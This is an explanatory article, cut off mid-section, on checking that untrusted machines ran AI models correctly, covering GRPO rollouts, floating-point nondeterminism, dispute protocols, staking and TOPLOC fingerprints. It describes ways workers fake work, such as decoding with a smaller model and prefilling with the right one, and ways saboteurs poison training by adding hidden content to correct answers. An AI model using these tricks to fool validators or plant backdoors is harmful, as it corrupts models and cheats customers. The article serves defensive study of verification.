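# Verifiable inference in decentralised AI training and open model networks

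## The work that untrusted machines do and how it can be faked

Verifiable inference is a set of methods for checking that someone else's computer ran a particular AI model correctly. Inference means running a trained model to get output. Training means adjusting the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves. The methods matter when the person who needs the work and the person whose machine does it are strangers. They usually are in decentralised training, where a project builds a model on graphics processors (GPUs) scattered over the internet, and in open networks that sell a model's answers.

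Decentralised networks are attractive because they can use spare capacity. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, point to designers' workstations, gamers' PCs and laboratory cards that stand idle for much of the day. But whoever pays for the work cannot watch the machine do it.

A worker is the machine that does the work, or its owner. Other terms for it in the literature are miner, node, peer and provider. A validator checks the worker's output and accepts or rejects it. A permissionless network lets anyone connect a machine, while a more cautious project keeps a list of approved participants. Most of the models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the parameters, so a validator can run the same model as the worker.

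### Rollouts, training updates and answers

One job for untrusted machines is to generate rollouts for reinforcement learning. A rollout is a model's complete attempt at a task. A program scores each attempt, and the trainer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained this way. Contributors' machines generated the rollouts, and a trusted cluster computed the changes to the weights.

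Other networks let strangers compute the updates to the model's weights. They do this mainly in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. Each worker takes a copy of the current model, trains it for several steps on its own portion of the data, and submits a pseudo-gradient, which is the difference between its starting and final weights. The network averages the submissions, applies the average to the shared model and begins another round. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a run of this kind that trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text, with 30 training steps between submissions. Anyone with eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre GPUs could join, whereas the earlier decentralised runs in the paper's comparison took only approved participants.

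The remaining job is to answer customers' prompts. An inference provider runs an open-weight model on its own hardware and charges for the output. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) points out that the customer has only the provider's claim that it is running the advertised model.

### How a language model produces text

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. For each new token, the model passes the text so far through its layers, which produce a long vector of numbers at the latest position, called the hidden state. A final multiplication turns the hidden state into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary (262,208 in Covenant-72B). A sampling rule then picks a token. Greedy sampling, which is a "temperature" setting of zero, always takes the token with the top score. At higher temperatures, the rule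 converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A number called the sampling seed fixes the draws, so the same scores with the same seed give the same token. The model then adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

Generating text in this way is called decode. The model cannot compute token 501 before it has token 500, so each step moves the model's weights from the GPU's main memory to its processing units to produce only one more token per text. Decode is slow mainly because the processing units spend much of their time idle until data arrives, not because of the arithmetic. Prefill, the other way of running the model, processes all the positions of an existing text in one parallel pass. The model does a prefill on every prompt before it decodes an answer.

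A validator can replay a worker's computation by feeding the prompt and the finished answer through the model together. This gives it the hidden state and logits at every position, which the worker should have computed while generating the answer. For a 2,000-token answer, the worker needed about 2,000 passes through the model, while the validator needs one. The mathematical operations are the same, but the single pass is faster because it keeps the GPU busy. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the throughput of prefill, which processes existing text in parallel, at three to five times that of decode, which generates one token at a time.

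That reduction in computation is useful but not huge. On Karvonen and colleagues' figures, a validator that replayed everything would still need a fifth to a third of the workers' combined capacity, which is reason enough to replay only a sample. Lin and Zhang see no real reduction. They say checking an answer takes about as much computation as producing it again, unlike in Bitcoin, where finding a valid hash takes enormous effort and checking one takes a single calculation.

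Validators can't save computation this way when they check training updates. Training already runs over known text in parallel, so reproducing a pseudo-gradient would take as much computation as the worker's original training.

### A round of GRPO

The usual reinforcement learning method in these networks is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. A round starts with a prompt, say a maths problem with a known solution, and the workers generate a group of answers to it. A program scores each answer, in the simplest case 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. GRPO then turns each reward into an advantage, a measure of how far the answer beat the rest of its group. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, give the formula:

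advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

With groups of four answers it works out like this:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The trainer makes the tokens of an answer with a positive advantage more likely and those of an answer with a negative advantage less likely. A successful answer gets a stronger push when it is the only success in its group than when it is one of two. If all four answers earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group, however much computation went into generating it. In INTELLECT-2, a step called for 16 answers to each of 256 prompts, and the trainer kept requesting more until it had a full batch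 of groups with mixed results. The computation this takes has prompted alternatives. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) tests a method that learns from one answer per prompt, though its baseline is still GRPO with eight answers per prompt.

Generation suits scattered machines because the answers are independent of one another, a slow worker just contributes fewer of them, and workers send back text, which is tiny compared with a set of gradients. Workers receive much more data than they send, since they need new weights after each step. INTELLECT-2's weight broadcasts moved 62 GB and took 14 minutes on average. To avoid waiting for them, workers generated with weights two or more steps old. Earlier trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model had shown no loss of performance from delays of up to four steps.

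Computing the update suits a single cluster, because the GPUs have to hold the weights, gradients and optimiser state between them and exchange data throughout. It also takes less computation than inference. Jaghouar and colleagues used roughly four times as much computation for inference as for training. Templar Research's *grail-v0*, which describes a smaller live network, cites that ratio as the reason for keeping one central trainer and paying outsiders only for rollouts. Because a known party runs the trainer, validators only have to check the text that comes in.

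### Why a worker would fake the work

Much of the faking saves the worker money. A worker whose customer pays for a large model can run a smaller one. It can also run a quantised version of the right model, stored or computed at lower numerical precision, which lowers the cost and slightly changes the output. It can cut an answer short to save generation time, or hand in text it already has. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to collect payment for a training update without computing one: copy another worker's submission before the round closes, or register several times and submit the same update under each name.

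*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial paid access points to commercial models. It reports that one charged the official price for GPT-5, but its responses appeared to come from GLM-4-9B, a cheap open model. This identification is based on the responses, without inspection of the server, but rounding is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Workers use other tricks to earn more. In the grail network, a worker's score rises steeply with the number of valid rollouts it delivers in each six-minute window. A worker that could choose its own tasks would pick easy ones or ones it had solved before. Templar Research saw workers change the first few tokens of an answer to plant a hint or the solution. The model then had nothing left to reason about, and its answers got shorter.

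A saboteur wants the model to misbehave. Blagoev and colleagues describe an attacker who submits correct answers, which earn the full reward, but adds extra content to them, such as a call to a code library that the attacker controls. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the honest participants' models learn the extra content along with the solution. Lidin and colleagues warn in the 2025 paper that where a network pools training updates, a single enormous pseudo-gradient can wreck the average if it gets in. A company that serves a model to customers can train a bias into it, or put a hidden system prompt (a block of standing instructions) in front of the customer's own.

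Cheating for profit and sabotage call for different remedies. Lin and Zhang argue that nobody has a motive to cheat in volunteer computing because it pays nothing, but they also mention that volunteer projects have long used random spot checks against saboteurs. The threat of losing a deposit works better on a worker who cheats for profit than on someone whose gain lies outside the network.

Some faults are accidental. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in the inference service of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that kept the sampler from choosing the most likely tokens. It went unnoticed for weeks. From the outside, such a bug can look like a dishonest shortcut.

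### Three questions for a validator

A validator may check whether the worker ran the right model, whether it sampled the tokens from that model, and whether the result is good to train on. Confirming one of these does not confirm the other two.

The least obvious gap is between running a model and sampling from it. Suppose a worker writes an answer with a small model, then passes the finished text through the right model in a single prefill. The worker then has the right model's hidden states for a text that model never wrote, and a validator that replays the text will find that they match. The trick takes little compute for the same reason that replay does. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that matching hidden states show only that a text and its activations are consistent with each other. Workers used this trick in grail's early deployment, decoding with a smaller model and switching to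 the correct one for the prefill.

Whether a result is good to train on is separate from whether the worker was honest. An honest worker can return a group of answers that all fail, and the trainer learns nothing from them. A saboteur's handwritten answer can be correct. A network can even judge training updates on usefulness alone. Lidin and colleagues' 2025 scheme lets workers vary their data and settings, because a worker that departs from its instructions by training on extra data improves the model. A paying customer, by contrast, bought the output of a particular model, so a good answer from another model still breaks the agreement.

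### Why honest runs disagree

The obvious check is to run the prompt again and see whether the same text comes out. Rounding defeats it.

Computers store fractional and very large numbers as floating-point values, which have a limited number of significant digits, so the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. If a machine that keeps three digits adds 1,230, 4 and 4 from left to right, it first gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230. The second 4 is lost in the same way, and the total is 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Real machines keep more digits but round in the same way. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰, which comes to 0 or 0.1 depending on where the brackets go. In another demonstration, adding the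 same eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders produced 102 different totals.

A model's layers compute long sums at every step, and the same request can return different numbers because the order of addition varies. Thinking Machines found that, during inference, the order varies with batch size. Servers process several users' requests together, the software splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes, and no user controls how busy the server is. The common explanation is that a GPU's parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines found that this isn't the cause during inference, since a server that receives exactly the same batch of requests twice returns exactly the same numbers.

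A validator on another machine may also get a different response because its hardware differs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the GPUs change a model's responses. The effect is worst in models that reason at length, where a small rounding difference near the start can change the rest of the chain of thought. Even on the worker's own machine, replaying a response through prefill might not reproduce the original numbers exactly, because ordinary software groups the same sums differently in prefill and decode.

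Thinking Machines measured the effect on finished text. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It used greedy sampling, so chance played no part in the choice of tokens. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

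A validator that compared whole texts would therefore reject nearly every honest worker. If it used any one of the 80 texts as its reference, at most 78 of the 1,000 runs would match. Very short answers might pass, but rollouts for reasoning tasks run to thousands of tokens. Comparing cryptographic hashes of the hidden states would also fail, because the smallest numerical difference changes the whole hash. Ong and colleagues criticise an earlier scheme for this reason.

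Replay removes part of the problem. The validator follows the worker's own text and judges each position by what came before it, so one early flip does not invalidate the comparison at later positions. A small numerical gap remains at each position, and the validator has to accept it while rejecting the small gap that quantisation leaves. The alternative is to remove the nondeterminism. Thinking Machines repeated the test with kernels (low-level GPU routines) that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. That guarantee holds as long as the hardware and software stay the same.

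## Repeating the computation exactly, with disputes and penalties

If honest machines agree to the last bit, any difference between two runs is a fault, and validators don't have to decide how large a difference to allow. But repeating a job takes as much computation as running it the first time. One scheme below gives every job to at least two workers. The others repeat a job only when somebody challenges it or a random check selects it, and most rely on a penalty to discourage cheating on jobs that aren't repeated.

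### Finding the first wrong step

In blockchains, an "optimistic" system accepts a result unless somebody challenges it. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) applied this approach to training. A client pays a worker to train a model, grows suspicious of the result and asks a validator to repeat the training. If the validator gets different weights, one of the two is wrong. The client can't tell which, and neither can a referee with only enough computing power to repeat a small piece of the run.

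The parties narrow the dispute using hashes, which are short strings computed from data. Any change to the data produces a completely different hash. Each party hashes the model's weights at regular checkpoints, then builds a Merkle tree by hashing those hashes in pairs and repeating the process on the results until one hash, the root, remains. A worker who has handed over the root can't later swap in a different checkpoint, because the root would no longer match.

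If the two roots match, every checkpoint matches and the audit ends. If they differ, the parties compare the pair of hashes just below the root. If the left-hand hashes differ, the first disagreement is in the first half of the run; otherwise, it is in the second half. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so a run with a checkpoint at each of a million steps takes about 20 rounds. The search ends at two neighbouring checkpoints, where the parties agree on the earlier one but not the later one. The referee can then run that one step from the agreed weights and check whose result it matches. A worker who won't reveal a hash in time fails the audit, and a validator who raised a false alarm can face a penalty too.

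All this assumes that two honest runs produce identical weights, but runs on different types of GPU don't. Srivastava and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings. Its accuracy was 89.9% on one, 90.2% on another and 90.7% on the third.

They fix this by computing with 64-bit numbers and rounding to 32 bits after each layer. Differences between GPUs start in the last few digits, so rounding usually removes them. Rounding fails when a value is almost exactly on a rounding boundary. When rounding to whole numbers, for example, one GPU might get 2.4999 and round to 2 while another gets 2.5001 and rounds to 3, and the runs then diverge. So the worker logs which way it rounded, and the validator copies the worker's choice wherever its own value is close to a boundary.

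With the log, every pairing of the three GPU types gave identical weights, both for ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) and for GPT-2, an early language model with 117 million. The worker's training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and the validator's 1.3 to 1.7 times. Storage is a bigger problem than speed, because the log for GPT-2 took up about 20 MB per step, which would add up to 20 terabytes over a million steps, although the validator needed only about 20 of the logged choices in each step. A dishonest worker could also pick rounding directions that lead towards a model it prefers. Srivastava and colleagues think this gives the worker too little influence to plant a chosen backdoor, since it must still use the right data and settings, but they leave open what it could achieve.

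### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute system from Gensyn, a company building a network of untrusted GPUs. The client gives the same job to two or more workers and accepts the output if they all agree. If they don't, a referee, who may be the client, works out who is wrong. One honest worker is enough to get the right result, even if most of the workers return a wrong one.

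Verde compares several checkpoints per round instead of using binary search. Hashing the full training state of Llama-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, takes about 15 seconds, which is too long to do after every step. Workers therefore save only a small number of checkpoints, say 20, and send the referee all the hashes at once. The referee finds the first interval that ends in a mismatch, and the workers rerun that interval with 20 more closely spaced checkpoints. This repeats until the interval is a single step. A million steps would need five rounds, and the workers would repeat less than 6% of the training. With 100 checkpoints at a time they would repeat about 1%, but the storage for Llama-8B would grow from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

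A single training step can still be too much for the referee to recompute, so the referee also searches within the step. Each step is a long list of operations, such as matrix multiplications, in a known order. For each operation, the workers record its type, the source of its inputs, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee looks for the first entry on which the workers differ. If they name different operations, the referee uses the client's description of the model to settle the dispute. If the input hashes differ, the referee traces the input back to its source. If the inputs match but the outputs differ, the referee computes that one operation, which is the only case in which it has to compute anything. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

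Gensyn wrote a library called RepOps that makes different GPUs produce identical results by fixing the order of the additions. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a long sum. A GPU can compute different entries at the same time, in any order, without affecting the result, but RepOps doesn't let it split up the sum inside an entry. RepOps needs no rounding logs, but it leaves part of the GPU idle. With RepOps, Llama-1B took 58% longer for inference and 67% longer for training on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 218% and 374% longer on the older and smaller T4. Llama-8B inference took 98% longer on an A100 with more memory. Since at least two workers do every job, each answer then takes roughly four times the ordinary computation.

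Even these measurements make the scheme look slightly better than it is, because they compare RepOps with ordinary 32-bit software, whereas models commonly run at lower precision. RepOps supports only 32-bit arithmetic, since GPUs follow a common standard less consistently at lower precision. It also covers only programs that fit on one GPU. If every worker on a job is dishonest, the referee will accept one of their wrong answers. Arun and colleagues leave it to future work to stop workers colluding and to pay them for taking part in disputes.

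### Making one server repeat itself

For an inference provider, the more immediate problem is the changing load on its own GPUs. Thinking Machines solved this with batch-invariant kernels. *CoRun* (2026) defines batch invariance as a request getting the same output regardless of which other requests are in its batch and its position among them.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding these kernels to SGLang, a popular program for serving models. The average slowdown was 34%, compared with 61.5% in the Thinking Machines version. SGLang's developers also added a sampling routine that derives its random noise from the seed alone, so the same scores and seed always give the same token, even at higher temperatures. LMSYS still recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

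A provider can't easily limit the slowdown to the customers who want checkable answers. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a server was handling ten ordinary requests when an eleventh arrived that needed a repeatable answer. All eleven had to move to the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%.

The slowdown can also be much worse than LMSYS found. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran larger models across four GPUs under loads up to the server's limit. The deterministic modes of SGLang and its rival vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. The highest figures come from servers whose queues kept growing, so they overstate the slowdown at a load the server can handle.

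Xin and colleagues traced much of the slowdown to the choice of kernel. A serving program normally has several fast kernels for the same job and picks one based on batch size. Two kernels that compute the same sum can round it differently, so the deterministic modes use one conservative kernel for everything. But many of the fast kernels are batch-invariant on their own. Detent keeps them and fixes in advance the few numbers that determine which one runs. This reduced the time per token to 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time. In a test on reinforcement learning rollouts, all 512 sampled answers were identical when the server generated them again in different batches, at 84% to 92% of normal throughput. *BlockLock* (2026) gets a similar result by fixing the shape of the batch, with an overhead of 5.4% to 6.9%, whereas vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled the time.

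By the end of 2026, a server could repeat its own work with little overhead. Repeating it on a stranger's machine is harder, because Detent's guarantee holds only for the same model on the same type and number of GPUs, with the same software and the same fixed settings. Those settings also have to suit the traffic. In one test, settings tuned for short chats made a server handling long documents 4.17 times slower. Anyone with a matching set-up can rerun a request and compare the bytes, but neither SGLang nor Detent includes a procedure for handling a mismatch.

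### EigenAI's challenge window

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) provides such a procedure. Its network uses EigenLayer, a service on the Ethereum blockchain that lets people who have already deposited coins there pledge the same coins as security for something else. Each worker puts up a stake, which the network can take if the worker cheats. This penalty is called slashing.

A customer's request specifies the GPU model, the driver version, the exact software package, the sampling settings and the seed. The worker runs it, signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the answer, and publishes the receipt with encrypted copies of the request and answer. Anyone may challenge the result for a set period. If someone does, the network draws a committee of validators, weighted by stake, who run the request again inside protected hardware that can decrypt the text without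 showing it to the machine's owner. Each validator votes on whether the new answer matches the worker's byte for byte. If fewer than two thirds vote that it does, the worker loses stake and the committee's majority answer replaces the original.

Alves and colleagues got identical results in all 10,000 runs on two machines with H100 GPUs. No outputs matched between an H100 and an A100. Faulty memory caused mismatches during testing until they turned on error correction. They measured a slowdown of only 1.8%, but this isn't comparable with the SGLang and vLLM figures because EigenAI builds on llama.cpp, a simpler program, and the speed test used a fixed batch of eight.

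In this system, one honest rerun is enough to expose a wrong answer, but punishing the worker requires honest validators holding two thirds of the stake. The rerun also happens only if someone requests it. Outsiders see only hashes and encrypted text, so they have no basis for choosing which answer to challenge. The customer can read the answer but may not notice that a slightly weaker model wrote it.

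### When random checks deter cheating

Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, explain why waiting for a challenger always lets some fraud through. Checking costs money and pays only when it catches a cheat, so self-interested validators would stop checking if nobody cheated, and cheating would become profitable again. In Zhang and Wang's example, running the model costs 1, the worker's payment is 1.2, the penalty is 150, and a validator who catches a cheat gains 100. At equilibrium, 0.98% of answers are undetected fakes, so a customer who sends 50 requests a day gets one about every two days. A heavier penalty wouldn't help, because validators would respond by checking less often.

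Zhang and Wang have the network choose jobs to check at random, at a fixed rate, whether or not anyone is suspicious. How high the rate must be follows from comparing what an honest worker and a cheat can expect to earn from a job. Let

- R be the payment for the job
- c be the cost of doing it honestly, and c′ the lower cost of cheating
- q be the chance that the network checks the job
- d be the chance that a check catches a cheat
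- S be the stake, which a caught cheat loses along with the payment.

An honest worker earns R − c. A cheat spends c′ and usually collects R, but with probability qd gets caught, goes without the payment and loses the stake. The cheat's expected profit is

(1 − qd)R − qdS − c′ = R − c′ − qd(R + S)

Honesty pays better when R − c is larger than this, which simplifies to

qd(R + S) > c − c′

The left side is the expected loss from getting caught, and the right side is the money saved by cheating. Suppose R = 1.2, c = 1 and c′ = 0.2, the network checks 5% of jobs, and a check always catches a cheat. Cheating saves 0.8, so R + S must exceed 0.8 ÷ 0.05 = 16. The stake S must therefore exceed 14.8, which is a little over 12 payments. With no stake, the network would have to check more than two thirds of the jobs.

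Zhang and Wang's own condition is q > c ÷ ((1 − r)(R + S)). It assumes that cheating costs nothing and that checks always work unless the job is sent for checking to a machine the cheat controls, which happens with probability r. If the payment R is 1.2, the stake S is 150 and the cheat controls 10% of the network, checking 0.735% of jobs is enough.

A stake that large would keep out the owner of a single gaming PC. Lin and Zhang propose holding back each payment for a week and using the worker's unpaid earnings as the stake instead. A worker who does 200 jobs a day has 1,400 payments at risk after a week, and the network can then deter cheating by checking fewer than one job in a thousand, even if a check misses a tenth of cheats. New workers have little to lose, so the network checks their first job and about 16 jobs in all before the reserve is full. The random number that selects jobs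 for checking is revealed only after the worker's receipt is on record, so workers can't tell in advance which jobs they need to do honestly.

### Where the condition breaks down

The required stake is sensitive to d and to any money the cheat can make elsewhere. If an outsider pays G for the tampering, the right side of the condition becomes c − c′ + G. The figures below come from changing one value at a time in the worked case.

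| Change | Stake must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 14.8 |
| A check catches half of cheats (d = 0.5) | 30.8 |
| A check catches a tenth of cheats (d = 0.1) | 158.8 |
| An outsider pays the cheat 10 per job | 214.8 |
| An outsider pays the cheat 100 per job | 2,014.8 |
| A check can't detect the cheating (d = 0) | No stake is enough |

Exact repetition on matching machines keeps d close to 1 for anything that changes the output. It can't detect a worker who does the job correctly but sells the customer's prompts, which is one reason Lin and Zhang would send outside workers only jobs that customers have agreed to let strangers read.

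Checks that wrongly fail honest workers do as much damage as checks that miss cheats. In the worked case, an honest worker makes a profit of 0.2 per job. If 5% of checks on honest work raise a false alarm, the worker loses about 0.04 per job on average, a fifth of the profit. A larger stake or more frequent checks would strengthen deterrence but raise the honest worker's losses in the same proportion. Lin and Zhang show that only the ratio of false alarms to detections therefore matters. If honest workers accept losing 1% of their income and a check catches 90% of cheats, no rate of checking works once the false alarm rate reaches 1%. This is the strongest argument for accepting the overhead of making runs identical, because then only hardware faults, such as EigenAI's bad memory, cause false alarms.

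Networks also take only part of a stake at a time because they fear false alarms. This creates another weakness, since each penalty reduces the stake from which the next is taken. Suppose a network takes 20% of the stake for each offence, and the worker in the example deposits 75. The first offence would cost the worker 15 plus the payment. With a 5% chance of a check, the expected loss is 0.81, just above the 0.8 that cheating saves. After one conviction, the stake falls to 60 and the expected loss to 0.66, so cheating is profitable from then on.

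Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) analyse this case in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*. Using published settings, they calculate that a worker who cheats persistently would earn 5.4% to 8.2% more than an honest one on EigenAI. On two similar networks, VeriLLM and Sertn, the gain would be 2.6% to 3.9% and 1.5% to 2.5% respectively. These figures assume a stake that only just meets the one-job condition. By their formula, if the network checks 1% of jobs, takes 20% per offence, and a worker has a 95% chance of staying from one day to the next, a stake about 4% larger removes the profit from constant cheating. The extra stake needed grows without limit as that chance approaches 100%, so the gap matters most for workers who plan to stay long.

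Taking the whole stake at the first offence closes the gap. Every cheat in Shang and colleagues' simulations then lost heavily, but an honest worker would also lose heavily after one false alarm. They propose checking suspicious workers more often, raising the penalty for those with a bad record, and keeping the stake locked for a while after a worker gives notice. In simulations of this scheme, the best steady cheat still came out about 3% ahead with a starting penalty of 20%, but had no advantage at 30%.

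Their model assumes an honest validator and leaves collusion as an open problem. Zhang and Wang allow for some collusion through r, but they also assume that two wrong answers never match unless the workers coordinated. Exact repetition undermines that assumption. All machines in their network use the same arithmetic and the same seed, so two workers who separately save money by running the same quantised version of a model would return the same wrong answer, and each would pass a check by the other. When answers differ, the network's nodes vote, and a two-thirds majority decides. If the shortcut became common enough, the honest worker would lose its stake.

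The stake also has to be worth something to the worker. Lin and Zhang propose paying workers in credits that can't be sold. This prevents speculation, but losing the credits hurts only workers who have a use for them.

A stake of any size won't deter a saboteur who doesn't care about money. With checks on 5% of jobs, a single corrupted answer has a 95% chance of getting through, while ten have a 60% chance of all getting through and fifty have about an 8% chance. Random checks can stop an attack that needs thousands of bad answers, as long as the attacker can't keep coming back under new names, but they offer little protection against an attack that needs only one.

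## How TOPLOC compares fingerprints of a model's activations

Repeating a computation exactly requires matching machines, and most of the spare hardware an open network could use doesn't match. TOPLOC, which Prime Intellect published in January 2025, lets the worker and the validator use different GPUs and software. The worker sends a short fingerprint of the model's hidden states along with the answer. The validator runs the answer through the model to recompute the hidden states, and accepts the work if the fingerprint is close enough to them. The fingerprint has to be small enough to send with every answer, and the tolerance has to allow for rounding differences from honest workers while still rejecting fingerprints from other models.

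### Earlier checks on hidden states

Handing over all of a worker's hidden states would take far more space than handing over the text. Ong and colleagues calculate that for Llama 3.1 70B, the final hidden states of 100,000 texts of 4,096 tokens each would fill 6.7 terabytes.

Hashing reduces a model's activations to very little data, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues showed in *VeriSplit* (2024). In their scheme for household devices, a security camera might use a games console to run its image-recognition model. The console hashes the inputs and outputs of every layer, combines the hashes into a Merkle tree and returns the root with its result. The camera can later select a layer, or a slice as small as 1% of one, request the values, check them against the root and recompute that piece.

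To save storage, the worker keeps only the original input and reruns the model when the verifier requests activations. The second run has to match the first bit for bit, which a server with a changing batch size can't guarantee, so honest workers would fail. Workers could instead keep the activations from the first run, but storing every layer's output takes even more space than storing the final hidden states.

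*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids exact matching by training small neural networks to recognise a particular model. The worker runs the model on the customer's prompt, feeds the hidden states into one small network and returns the result, a vector of about 4 KB. The customer feeds this vector into a second small network, which predicts a label that the customer can also compute from the prompt. Training makes the prediction accurate only when the hidden states came from the right model.

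A worker that could compute the label could skip the model and search directly for a vector that produces the right prediction. This worked 99.9% of the time in Sun and colleagues' tests, so they make the label depend on a secret that the customer knows. The worker receives only a scrambled version of the secret to feed into its network.

The check takes less than a hundredth of a second, and the customer doesn't need a copy of the large model. In tests on five models with 13 to 70 billion parameters, SVIP wrongly failed 3.0% to 4.4% of honest responses and passed at most 2.4% of responses from six smaller models. False alarms are too frequent to justify taking a worker's stake after one failure, but Sun and colleagues calculate that combining 30 queries brings both error rates below one in 100,000.

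SVIP's secret makes it hard to use in an open network. A trusted platform has to train neural networks for each model, hand out the secrets and guard the neural network that scrambles them. A worker can pose as a customer to collect secrets, then learn to unscramble new ones. With a million examples, this attack recovered 60% to 92% of secrets it hadn't seen, depending on the model. Sun and colleagues propose limiting how quickly the platform issues secrets and retraining everything after it has issued 200,000. A permissionless network has no obvious party to trust with this job, and it can't easily stop one person from registering many customer accounts. The vector also depends only on the prompt, so a worker could run the right model on the prompt and write the answer with one that is cheaper to run.

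TOPLOC relies on no secret information and needs no training. Anyone with the model's weights and a GPU large enough to run the model can check a fingerprint.

### From hidden states to 258 bytes

The worker makes one fingerprint for the prompt and one for every 32 tokens of the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the final hidden state at each token has 4,096 numbers, so a block of 32 tokens has 131,072. The worker keeps the 128 with the largest magnitudes and records the position (index) and value of each.

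Storing the 128 indices and values directly would take 768 bytes, since each index needs 4 bytes and each value 2. TOPLOC avoids storing the indices by fitting a curve. Just as two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola, 128 points with different horizontal positions determine a single polynomial with 128 coefficients. The worker uses the indices as horizontal positions and the values as heights, and sends only the coefficients. The validator doesn't need the indices because it can find the largest values itself during the replay.

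The coefficients take 2 bytes each because TOPLOC works with whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock. This also prevents rounding errors in the curve. But the indices can exceed the limit, so the worker first divides each one by a number called the modulus and keeps the remainder. If two indices left the same remainder, the curve would need two heights at one point. The worker therefore starts with a modulus of 65,497, which just fits in 2 bytes, and counts down until all 128 remainders are different.

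As a toy example, suppose the three largest values in a block are 59, 25 and 14, at indices 5, 12 and 20.

| Modulus | Remainders of 5, 12 and 20 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5, 5, 6 | 5 and 12 collide |
| 8 | 5, 4, 4 | 12 and 20 collide |
| 9 | 5, 3, 2 | All different |

With a modulus of 9, the curve must pass through the points (5, 59), (3, 25) and (2, 14). In ordinary arithmetic, the only parabola that fits is 2x² + x + 4. The fingerprint consists of the modulus, 9, and the coefficients 2, 1 and 4.

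The validator replays the text and finds its own three largest values. Suppose they are at the same indices, but the second is 24 instead of 25 because of rounding. The validator computes the remainders of the indices, puts them into the polynomial and gets 59, 25 and 14, so only the second value differs, and only slightly. Now suppose the validator's third-largest value is at index 16 instead of 20. The remainder is then 7, and the polynomial gives 109, which is unrelated to the value at index 16. A disagreement about which values are largest therefore usually produces a large error in the values.

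A real fingerprint has 256 bytes of coefficients and 2 bytes for the modulus. A 2,000-token answer from Llama 3.1 8B needs 63 fingerprints, or about 16 KB. The raw hidden states would take 8,192 bytes per token, for a total of about 16 MB, or about a thousand times as much.

### How close is close enough

TOPLOC's main tests use bf16, a common 16-bit number format for language models. A bf16 number has a sign bit, 8 bits for the exponent, which sets the power of two, and 7 bits for the mantissa, which holds the remaining digits. For example, 6.5 is 1.625 × 2², so the exponent is 2 and the mantissa stores the 0.625 as 80 steps of 1/128. The next larger bf16 number has 81 steps and equals 6.53125.

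For each of its 128 largest values, the validator compares the exponent with the one from the worker's polynomial. If they differ, it counts a mismatch. If they agree, it records how many steps apart the mantissas are. It rejects the fingerprint if any of these is true:

- more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ
- the mean mantissa difference is above 10 steps
- the median mantissa difference is above 8 steps.

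An early version of the software from Ong and colleagues expresses the first limit as 90 matching exponents, which comes to the same thing.

Ten steps amount to between 4% and 8% of a value, depending on where it lies between two powers of two. Two unrelated mantissas would differ by about 43 steps on average, so a wrong model is unlikely to pass by luck. But the limits also allow changes much larger than a typical rounding error. In one example from the library's documentation, Ong and colleagues increase every activation by 1%. All the exponents still match, and the mean mantissa differences are only 1 to 2 steps.

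An honest worker can get exponent mismatches in two ways. A value just below 8 has a different exponent from 8 itself, so a tiny error near that boundary can change a number's exponent. Rounding can also swap the order of the 128th and 129th largest values, so the worker and the validator keep slightly different sets of values.

### Why the largest values survive rounding

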